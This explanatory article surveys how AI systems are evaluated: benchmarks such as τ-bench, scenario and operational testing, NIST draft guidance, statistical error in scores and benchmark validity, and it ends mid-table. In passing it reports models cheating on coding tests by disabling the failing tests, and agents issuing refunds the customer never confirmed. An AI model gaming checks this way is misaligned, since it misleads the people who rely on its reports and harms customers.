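# Benchmark and operational testing of AI systems: what each measures, where each falls short, and what a testing standard needs to cover

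## What benchmark tests and operational tests are

A benchmark test gives an AI system a fixed set of tasks and scores the results by a fixed rule. An operational test examines a complete system with its intended users, in the conditions where it is or will be used. Developers announce new models with tables of benchmark scores, which buyers compare. These scores show how a model did on the benchmark's tasks, but not whether a system built on that model will do a particular job well, which operational tests are meant to find out.

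An online shop's refund assistant shows the difference. The assistant chats with customers, looks up their orders, applies the shop's returns policy and issues refunds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for nearly this job. It simulates a shop with 500 customer accounts, 50 products, 1,000 orders and a written policy. The AI agent (a language model that can act through software) has 15 tools for reading and changing the shop's records. A second language model plays the customer, following a brief that the agent never sees.

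In one of the 115 retail tasks, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The brief and the policy together allow only one correct outcome, in which the agent returns the water bottle to her credit card and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. A program compares the final database with the expected one, searches the messages for the two numbers, and gives a score of one or zero.

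### What the score tells the shop

In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks. Scores have risen a great deal since. In 2026 LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*, a leaderboard for the retail part of the successor benchmark τ²-bench, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.919. If a supplier quotes the shop a figure like that, and a rival's model scored 70 per cent on the same tasks, the shop learns that the supplier's model is better at keeping track of a conversation, following written rules and changing the right records, at least in the imitation shop. The shop can reasonably use that comparison to draw up a shortlist.

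The score leaves out the shop's own policy, its order software and the cost of mistakes. Sending a customer $5 too much and sending $500 to a stranger both score zero. An agent can also earn a perfect score while breaking the policy, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, by issuing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed.

The choice of model to play the customer can also change an agent's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer model. GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks was 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

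They also had people play the customer. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks that the agent had never solved in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks that it had always solved. The simulated success rate across the six levels therefore averages 50 per cent. With participants in the United States the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, which is close to that average, but the differences at individual levels were much larger. On tasks that it had solved in 60 per cent of simulated runs, it succeeded in 39.0 per cent of conversations with people. On tasks that it had never solved in simulation, it succeeded in 30.8 per cent. Some of the gap on those unsolved tasks is probably luck, since the agent may have failed a task five times by chance. The difference between groups of customers is harder to attribute to chance. The agent succeeded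 in 50.6 per cent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

A larger experiment helps to explain why simulated customers give misleading results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-bench tasks, 50 of them about airline bookings, with 451 people and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to supply all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. This created an "easy mode" in which the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. The participants' ratings of the service also had little relation to the benchmark's binary scores.

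GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger agent may cope better with awkward customers, so the sizes of these gaps may differ today. But a shop still can't work out the gap for its own customers from the benchmark score.

### Models, systems and use cases

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model as people use it, together with its instructions, tools, data sources, safeguards and interface. Two shops can license the same model but have different systems if one lets the model issue any refund under $50 without approval and the other has a clerk approve every refund.

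The same weakness can do different damage in a model and in a system. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), gives the example of language models making things up. A general-purpose model may state a false historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. If the chatbot can take actions, it may process the wrong refund or tell a customer that it has done something it has not. Singapore AISI concludes that a strong leaderboard result does not guarantee fitness for deployment, since a model may still fail once a developer connects it to company data, adds safeguards and uses it in multi-turn conversations.

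A use case is a stated purpose together with its users, inputs, surroundings and consequences of error. "Handling refunds" is not a use case because it gives only a purpose. A fuller version would be handling refund requests made in English, by chat, by a particular shop's customers, for orders under $200, with a clerk on call. It would also state that a wrong payment loses the shop money and a wrong refusal may lose it a customer.

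A benchmark tests every system under the same conditions. According to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Cambridge, any difference between two systems' results must then come from the systems. A scenario test uses people or realistic tasks to imitate the intended use, under conditions that the tester sets. The experiments that put people into τ-bench were scenario tests, because the people typing the messages were acting out a brief and none of them was waiting for their own money. In an operational test, the shop would connect the assistant to its real order system, let real customers use it (perhaps a small share of them at first) and record what happened.

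### Verification and validation

People in AI use the words evaluation, testing, verification and validation loosely, and the US government groups them together as TEVV. NIST, the US standards institute, defines each one separately in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). These definitions are proposals, and NIST still listed the document as a draft outline at the end of July 2026.

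Evaluation is the broadest term, covering any documented way of determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing is a method of evaluation that uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure some characteristic. Interviewing users is another method. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, so the same test can serve either.

Verification checks a system against its written specification. Suppose the specification for the refund assistant forbids refunds larger than the price paid, and requires an order number and the customer's confirmation before any payment. An engineer who has never visited the shop can verify that the assistant follows these rules using only the specification and a copy of the system. Validation checks whether the system meets the needs of a particular intended use. NIST points out that this requires the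 evaluator to know the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements.

A system can pass one and fail the other. If half of the shop's sales are gifts, many of the people asking for refunds will have no order number. The assistant will pass verification because it follows the specification and turns them all away, but it will be useless to those customers.

The distinction also affects who can do the work. NIST notes that a model's developer knows the model in depth but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the technical insight. A developer can therefore verify its model and run benchmarks on it, but cannot validate it for a use it doesn't know about. Benchmarks can still play a part in validation if evaluators start from the use case. In one of the outline's examples, evaluators interview users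 about their needs and then benchmark the system against those needs.

"Operational test" is the established term, although it does not quite fit NIST's definition of testing when that definition is applied strictly. A shop that repeats its procedure next month will not have the same customers with the same complaints.

### Technology, scenario and operational evaluation

Biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or voices, faced the same problem a generation earlier. Vendors quoted impressive accuracy figures, but buyers wanted to know how well the systems would work at their own sites. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin and colleagues, 2000), written at NIST, addressed this problem by dividing evaluations into three kinds.

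Technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored data. In the Feret face-recognition tests of 1996 and 1997, research groups received one set of images for developing their systems, and the organisers then tested the systems on images held back from the groups. Each system had to process 3,816 images. Because the images were stored, every group could take the same test. The organisers could also control how hard it was. The easiest category paired photographs taken on the same day under the same lighting, and the hardest paired photographs taken at least a year and a half apart.

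Scenario evaluation tests a complete system in a modelled application, such as checking the identity of people who enter a secure room. Each system uses its own camera, so the systems receive slightly different data even when testers collect it as close together in time as possible. Operational evaluation measures a specific system in a specific application. The article's example is the performance of "system X" on people entering "secure building Y".

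Seven years later, ISO/IEC (2007), the joint committee of two international standards bodies, published detailed requirements for technology and scenario evaluation as ISO/IEC 19795-2. This part of the standard does not cover operational evaluation. According to the document, testers with stored samples from N people can compare everyone with everyone, which lets them estimate false match rates down to about one in N² instead of one in N. For 1,000 people, that means about one in a million instead of one in a thousand. They can also rerun the whole test as often as they like with little extra effort.

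Because scenario evaluations use live people, they cannot be repeated exactly. Phillips and colleagues wrote that testers can only retest under similar conditions, while ISO/IEC calls the results "quasi-repeatable" if the testers control the surroundings and the human factors. However, testers can observe things that stored samples don't contain, such as how long each person takes and how much a second attempt helps.

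The table applies the division to the refund assistant.

| | Technology evaluation | Scenario evaluation | Operational evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the refund assistant | Benchmark with stored tasks | Recruited people act as customers of a trial shop | Actual customers use the assistant in the actual shop |
| What it adds | Many cases at low cost | Human behaviour, time taken, repeated attempts | Real stakes, real software, the shop's own mix of requests |
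| Repeatability | High | Approximate | The procedure repeats; the conditions do not |
| Comparison between systems | Direct | Fair if testers match people and conditions | Weak across different shops or seasons |

τ-bench fits the table imperfectly. It contains conversations, which makes it look like a scenario test, but no person takes part, and so it belongs with technology evaluation. Its repeatability is also looser than that of a file of photographs, because the simulated customer words its messages differently on each run.

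Results in the last column are the hardest to compare. If a shop finds in December that its assistant settles 85 per cent of refund requests correctly, the figure is of little use for judging a rival product that another shop tried in June. That may not matter to the shop, which wanted to know about its own assistant, but it would matter a great deal to someone choosing among twenty models.

According to ISO/IEC, the value of technology evaluation, too, for predicting performance in use depends on a condition, which is that the operator can consistently obtain samples of the same format and quality as those in the test. A benchmark score therefore predicts performance in the shop only to the extent that the shop's customers behave like the benchmark's customers.

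### How much evaluation work goes to each

Burden and colleagues sorted more than 125 papers on AI evaluation into six groups, with a few papers counted in more than one. Benchmarking accounted for 72 papers, or 57 per cent. The smallest group had four papers, or 3.2 per cent, on the real-world impact of AI systems. These studies most often used trials that treat the AI's help as an intervention and measure what it changes. The reviewers suggest that this group is small because experiments with people in realistic settings face ethical constraints, are hard to organise, and progress more slowly than AI does, so results about a new system may arrive too late to be useful.

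These percentages describe the papers the reviewers picked, which were not a random sample of the field. The reviewers warn that benchmarking may be overrepresented because of recent research trends. But they also deliberately looked for papers unlike one another, which would tend to inflate the percentages for rare kinds.

The real-world impact group also doesn't match operational testing exactly. One of its example papers studies how helpful people find language models for mathematics, which is closer to a scenario test. Some operational studies fall under TEVV, a group of ten papers that leans towards self-driving cars and other systems that act in the physical world. A shop that tests a refund assistant on its own customers seldom publishes a paper about it. The true share of operational testing could well be higher than 3 per cent, but most published information about how AI systems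 perform still comes from benchmarks.

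## How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A benchmark score is usually an average of many marks. Evaluators make several choices when they turn a model's answers into marks, and some of these choices can change a score by more than the difference between rival models.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model answers university chemistry questions. One question asks for the pH, a measure of acidity, of a 0.01 molar solution of hydrochloric acid, and offers four answers (1, 2, 7 and 12). The correct answer is 2.

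### From a question to a mark

The evaluator probably took this question from an existing benchmark, along with the builder's choices about subject, difficulty and format. If most of the questions are this easy, every strong model will score close to 100 per cent and she won't learn which is best.

She also has to decide which questions to hold back. Evaluators often adjust their instructions until a model performs well, and a score on the questions they used for the adjustments is likely to be too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends three separate sets of questions in *Best Practice* (2026): two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the set-up, and 20 to 30 per cent that the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is over.

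Test software then puts the question into a prompt. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares two common ways of doing this. In a "cloze" prompt, the model receives the question without the list of answers, and the software checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. In the other style, named after the benchmark MMLU, the prompt lists the answers with letters and the model picks a letter. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7 per cent with cloze prompts and 81.3 per cent with lettered answers. Falcon-7B's score fell from 40.2 per cent with cloze prompts to 25.9 per cent with lettered answers, about what it would get by guessing.

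These are old models, and current ones may cope better with an unfamiliar format. But the software used to run a test can also change scores, even when everyone believes they are running the same test. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison in which three programs for running MMLU gave the same models different scores and ranked them in different orders.

The evaluator also chooses the model's settings. A higher reasoning effort, which lets the model work for longer before answering, generally raises scores and costs more. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, though the network warns that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the provider batches requests. The same model may also give different results when served by two companies if one stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. Tools also matter, because with a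 calculator the pH question tests little beyond knowing the formula, and with web search the model might find the question and its answer online.

Now suppose the model replies, "The pH is about two." A chemist would mark this correct, but a program that requires an exact match with "2" would give it zero. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of evaluating language models: people can express the same answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising equivalent answers are themselves language models.

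Evaluators have several ways around the problem, each with drawbacks. Multiple-choice questions make marking mechanical but limit what evaluators can ask. For programming tasks, the software can run the model's code against tests, although models sometimes cheat by disabling the tests that fail. Human graders can judge free text, but they are slow, expensive and biased in some ways. A second language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it will make some mistakes, so the network recommends checking its marks against human marks on a representative sample.

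A refusal also usually scores zero. If a safeguard stops a model from answering a question about toxic chemicals, the score will understate what the model knows, though it may correctly reflect what a customer would get. The network therefore wants evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on.

If the model attempts the pH question five times and gets it right three times, the evaluator has to combine the five results into one score. The average is 60 per cent. A majority vote gives full marks, and so does pass@5, which counts a question as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. A rule that requires five successes gives zero. Pass@5 makes sense for a programmer who can try five pieces of code and keep one that works. It would be a poor measure for the refund assistant, because the shop cannot send five payments and then keep only the best one.

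Finally, the evaluator averages the results. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 per cent of 150 chemistry questions and all 50 physics questions. Counting every question equally gives 85 per cent, while averaging the two subject scores gives 90 per cent. MMLU has 57 subjects of different sizes, and Biderman and colleagues report that the choice of averaging method alone moves its results by several percentage points, and that reports often omit which method was used.

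A published table may then reduce all of this to one number per model. The network asks evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs and to record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and the settings. Developers have commercial reasons to disclose less. Biderman and colleagues describe published evaluations as advertisements, and point out that outsiders cannot rerun a test on a model the developer has never released.

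### What the official guidance asks for

NIST AI 800-2 is a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It comes from CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates advanced AI (NIST renamed it CAISSI later in 2026). According to NIST's announcement of 30 January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or independently test AI systems.

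Under the part on objectives, one of three in the draft, evaluators should write down how they will use the result and what ability they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. They should then document what each candidate benchmark measures, and whether it measures that ability directly or by proxy. A school that wants a model to explain chemistry to pupils, for example, would have to acknowledge that multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for explaining. Construct validity is the extent to which a benchmark measures the ability it is named for, and careful marking cannot establish it.

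The part on running the test covers the procedure from prompts to scoring. Evaluators should aim for results they can compare across models, conditions that resemble real use, and a reasonable cost. These aims can conflict. For example, a prompt that closely imitates one shop's customers will make the result harder to compare with anyone else's. Evaluators should also track their results and look for bugs and cheating. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI considers the decision whether to allow internet access particularly important, since access can let answers leak into the test.

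Under the part on analysis and reporting, evaluators should give standard errors or confidence intervals, which show how far a score might be off by chance. They should also share the details of the test, consider publishing results for individual questions, and limit their claims to what the benchmark covers. NIST considers releasing full transcripts an emerging practice.

According to Smith, the draft describes automated benchmarks as working best on tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well on tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. The pH question meets all three conditions, while judging whether an explanation of pH helps a struggling fifteen-year-old meets none of them well. The refund assistant falls in between, because a program can verify the final payment but not whether the customer felt fairly treated.

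NIST also suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. They do take less of these to run, but an organisation without expertise is the least likely to notice that a benchmark's tasks differ from its own.

Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The international network still cited the initial draft in July. On 24 November, NIST published a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is how much a system improves people's ability to carry out a task, and SI stands for super intelligence.

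The network's document builds on AI 800-2 but has a narrower purpose. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the network's British member, the AI Security Institute, describes it as the network's first best-practice guidance. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run tests that other people have built. It gives more detail than a general framework would on getting a model to perform at its best, and the three-way split of questions is part of that advice.

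The network also recommends that evaluators always grade all models in the same way, but it allows different prompts for different models if the aim is to find out what each can do. With Mixtral and Falcon, for example, any single prompt style would have understated what one of them could do. If the aim is to find out how a particular prompt will work in a product, the evaluator should keep that prompt fixed.

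The document does not cover tests of AI agents, which AI 800-2 includes, or how to interpret results. The second omission is more serious for a buyer, because an evaluator could follow the network's advice exactly, report a score with its margin of error, and still have no guidance on what anyone can conclude from the score.

### How precise a score is

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A model that answers 178 of them correctly scores 89.9 per cent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes two questions that this score can be used to answer.

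Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these 198 questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, from which the 198 are treated as a sample. Most people who read a score want generalised accuracy, because the model will be used on other questions.

The usual way to estimate the error uses the share of correct answers, p, and the number of questions, n:

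standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is 0.9 and n is 198, so the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or about 0.021. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is about 4 percentage points. The model's generalised accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 94 per cent.

The same formula usually gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Suppose a model always answers the same 178 questions correctly and always fails the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 89.9 per cent every time the evaluator repeats the test, so there is no error to estimate. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain by about 4 points, because a different set of 198 questions might have contained 12 or 28 that it cannot answer.

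An erratic model could get the same score by having a 90 per cent chance of success on every question. In its case all of the uncertainty comes from luck on the day, and repeating the test reduces it. If the evaluator runs each question k times, the standard error for generalised accuracy becomes:

standard error = √((B + W/k)/n)

B is the variance between questions, or how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. W is the average variance within a question, or how much the model's results differ when it repeats the same question. With one run per question, the two add up to p(1 − p), which gives the simple formula. For the erratic model B is zero, so five runs per question shrink the interval from 4 points either way to about 2. For the steady model W is zero, so only more questions would shrink the interval.

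Real models fall between these extremes. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3 from February 2026, confirms the pattern on GPQA-Diamond, where the simple formula's intervals were much too wide for benchmark accuracy and valid but less precise for generalised accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions.

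This matters because developers announce small leads. A 2-point lead on GPQA-Diamond is a difference of four questions. Suppose the higher-scoring model alone got 14 questions right, and the other alone got 10 right. A fair coin tossed 24 times gives a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Suppose instead that the higher-scoring model alone got four right, and the other alone got none. Four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. On single runs, neither result is good evidence that one model is better at this kind of question.

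*Don’t Pass@𝑘*, a paper on evaluating models over repeated trials, proposes a simpler rule: declare no winner when the two intervals overlap. This would prevent many unsupported claims that one model is better than another. The rule is stricter than necessary when both models answer the same questions, because comparing their results question by question can detect a difference even when the intervals overlap.

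The formula also shows how much precision is lost when an evaluator holds questions back for the final test. If she keeps about a quarter of GPQA-Diamond for it, as the network's starting percentages imply, the test has about 50 questions, and the interval at a score of 90 per cent grows to 8 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take nearly 3,500 questions. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of each set is what typically matters.

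All of these figures are optimistic because they treat the questions as a random sample from a population. No list of all possible graduate science questions exists, and the builders of a benchmark include the questions they manage to write and check. The interval also leaves out errors that affect every question in the same way, such as an unsuitable prompt or answers that leaked into the training data, and adding more questions of the same kind will not reveal them.

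### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The simple formula uses only the total number of correct answers. It ignores which questions a model got wrong and how other models did on them. Keller and colleagues recommend a method that uses this information, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which is established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators. (The "model" here is a statistical one.) A simple version looks like this:

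ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

In this equation, p is the chance that a given AI model answers a given question correctly. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas p must stay between 0 and 1. The method sets average difficulty at 0. An AI model with an ability of 2.2 has a 90 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, but its chance falls to 77 per cent at a difficulty of 1 and 55 per cent at a difficulty of 2.

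The analyst fits the equation to all the AI models' answers at once. The method estimates a separate ability for each AI model, but it treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. Treating the difficulties this way makes the method "mixed" and lets the analyst draw conclusions about questions outside the benchmark.

Keller and colleagues tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to plain averages, but the intervals were narrower, even than those from a method that also used repeated runs. This precision depends on extra assumptions, and the narrow interval may be wrong if the difficulties don't follow the assumed curve, for instance because a benchmark mixes trivial questions with nearly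 impossible ones. NIST notes that GLMMs offer some ways to check for this.

The difficulty estimates may be more useful to a benchmark's builders than the narrower intervals. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. Median difficulty for the models was almost the same whether the question writers had labelled questions as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates or expert-level. NIST leaves open whether different things are hard for people and for language models, or the labels were poor to begin with.

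The method can also separate steady from erratic performance, which an average score cannot do. A set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. "Penguins in a Table" asks questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the table questions, the models tended to be consistent when they repeated a question, and most of the variation was between questions. On the logic questions, they were more likely to give a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

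Some AI researchers have begun to use GLMMs for similar purposes. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) adjusts for each prompt because its tests repeat the same prompts with and without web search. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models' answers to yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, and adjusts for each paper. It finds no evidence of a difference between four of the models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but there may be a difference too small to detect with 200 papers.

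### What an average over single runs hides

A person who uses an AI system for work cares whether it will succeed every time, or nearly so. If the refund assistant has a 90 per cent chance of handling a certain request correctly, and each attempt is independent, its chance of getting eight such requests right in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent.

A benchmark score of 90 per cent isn't enough to support that calculation. A steady assistant might always succeed on nine kinds of request and always fail on the tenth. For any of the nine, its chance of eight successes in a row is 100 per cent. The shop could send the tenth kind to a clerk and let the assistant handle the rest. It couldn't do this with an erratic assistant that had the same score, because any request might go wrong. Running each task only once isn't enough to distinguish the two assistants.

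Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports an attempt to measure this. Researchers there tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They used twelve measures, which they grouped under four headings:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
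- Robustness is whether it copes with changes such as a reworded request or a software fault.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety is whether it keeps to set limits, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. Agents often handled software faults well, such as a service that failed to respond, but failed when the researchers reworded the request. Most agents could not predict which tasks they would complete and which they would fail, so a refund assistant with this weakness could not identify the cases where it should call the clerk.

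The researchers also used a language model to check full transcripts from τ-bench, the simulated shop, for broken rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which an average score doesn't show.

The Princeton University researchers tested a limited set of benchmarks and call their findings preliminary. Models released during 2026 may be more reliable. Some of the apparent unreliability also came from grading errors in τ-bench. An agent could solve a task, report high confidence and still be scored as overconfident because the answer key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, predictability improved for almost every agent.

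A consistency score can also mislead, because an agent that fails every task in the same way is perfectly consistent. Five runs per task can easily miss an agent's failures. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on a task will succeed in all five runs 59 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the agent's chance of success on one task is above 90 per cent, an evaluator would need to see 29 successes in a row, or 299 to be as confident that it is above 99 per cent. Few benchmarks repeat a task that often, though a busy shop may receive that many similar requests in a week.

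The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in AI 800-2. They say the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also want reports to distinguish between systems that assist a person and systems that act alone. An agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough for a shop where a clerk approves every refund, but not for one where the agent sends the money itself.

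## Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of them correctly and its developer announces that the model reasons well. The score may be precise, but the announcement is about reasoning in general, which the benchmark does not test.

### From a score to a claim

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, distinguish four parts of drawing a conclusion from a benchmark score. The phenomenon is the ability or property the builders want to measure, which for GSM8K is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is what the model has to do (solve short word problems), and the metric is the rule for scoring it (a program checks whether the answer matches exactly). The claim is what somebody concludes from the score. The claim "this model is safe" can be broken down in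 the same way. The phenomenon might be refusing to help with crimes, the task a set of dangerous requests, and the metric the share of them that the model refuses.

Larger claims need more support. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

An inference from a benchmark rests on the measured scores of a set of models and the assumptions that someone adds to them. Inferring generalised accuracy (how well a model would do on similar problems) takes three assumptions: the problems are independent of the model (it did not train on them, for example), they are a random sample, and there are enough of them. Inferring that the model reasons well also requires assuming that whatever lets it solve word problems lets it reason about contracts and timetables. GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems, can therefore be valid for the first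 inference but not the second.

Benchmarks have failed at each of the four links. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks, poorly defined the phenomenon it was meant to measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) reports that GLUE's builders did not work from a systematic list of the skills that understanding requires. They collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped tasks with licensing problems, complex formats or too little room for improvement. The remaining tasks did not properly cover negation or how context changes a sentence's meaning.

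Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark made only of questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Entrants may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

WikiFact, a benchmark of factual knowledge, scores answers by exact matching, as in the pH example, so it can reward the wrong thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran WikiFact without the worked examples that an earlier study, HELM, had included in its prompts. The three models tested in both studies ranked in a different order. Desai and colleagues concluded that the scores partly reflected how well each model kept to the answer format, and they dropped WikiFact from their analysis. With just three models to compare, this is only weak evidence of how much the format mattered.

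The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is weak evidence of bias because it also depends on how well a model reasons. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy rankings correlated more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in announcements of new commercial models.

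### The criticism of "general" benchmarks

Raji and colleagues made the wider argument in 2021, before chatbots were in common use. They argued that a benchmark cannot measure "general" ability, because any dataset is finite and reflects the choices of the people who made it. Adding more tasks does not make it represent vision or language as a whole. They compare such benchmarks to the museum in the Sesame Street book that gave the paper its title, which claims to contain everything in the whole wide world but has a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside.

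Their other main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its categories come from an existing English word database and range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". An analysis of the 2011 version traced 45 per cent of the images to the United States and only about 1 per cent each to China and India. Companies nevertheless drew broad conclusions from such benchmarks. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

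Raji and colleagues want builders to reserve benchmarks for concrete tasks with a stated scope. To study broader abilities, they suggest other methods, such as audits, error analysis, and test sets designed systematically around particular skills.

A 2021 position paper shows that no benchmark covers everything, but a score may still be evidence about what the benchmark leaves out. A twenty-word spelling test, for example, gives a teacher some idea of how a pupil will spell other words. We need data to find out whether benchmarks work the same way, and the position paper could not supply it.

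### Coverage, agreement and prediction

Researchers borrow three main kinds of evidence from psychological testing. One is content validity, the extent to which a test covers its whole subject. A benchmark named as a test of programming has low content validity if it contains only Python.

Convergent validity is how closely tests of the same thing agree. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model above average on one should be above average on the other. Discriminant validity requires that the two also agree with each other more than either does with a geography quiz. Otherwise, the scores may reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

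Predictive validity is how well a score predicts something outside the test. For example, *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites research in which high scores on medical exam questions did not predict performance on real clinical records.

A benchmark can have one kind of validity and lack another. For example, two programming benchmarks may agree perfectly because both test only Python. A benchmark can also give the same result every time and still miss much of its subject, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes.

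### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how carefully benchmark builders deal with these problems. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one, and answered 21 questions about each.

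Nearly every article had a weakness. 78.2 per cent defined the phenomenon being measured, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. In 61.2 per cent, the phenomenon combined several abilities, which makes a single score harder to interpret.

Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3 per cent, the builders chose questions purely because they were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0 per cent they did so partly for that reason. Only 17.1 per cent used any random sampling, which the usual margin of error assumes.

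Exact matching was the most common metric, used at least in part by 81.3 per cent of the papers. Only 16.0 per cent reported uncertainty or ran statistical tests when comparing models. Just over half (53.4 per cent) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31.2 per cent compared it with a more realistic setting.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers each assessed the same 46 articles, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review. It mostly reflects what the articles reported, so a good benchmark that was poorly documented would look weak.

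The review ends with eight recommendations. The table sets them beside Bean and colleagues' own assessment of GSM8K.

| Recommendation | What builders should do | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State its scope and measure its parts separately | Clear definition, but reading and logic share one score |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for other skills and for answer formats | Arithmetic also affects scores; the calculator is not part of the benchmark |
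| Construct a representative dataset | Sample the whole range of tasks and check the items | Varied, checked questions, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what changed and compare old and new results | New questions, so the problem does not arise |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for leaked questions and hold some back | No held-back set |
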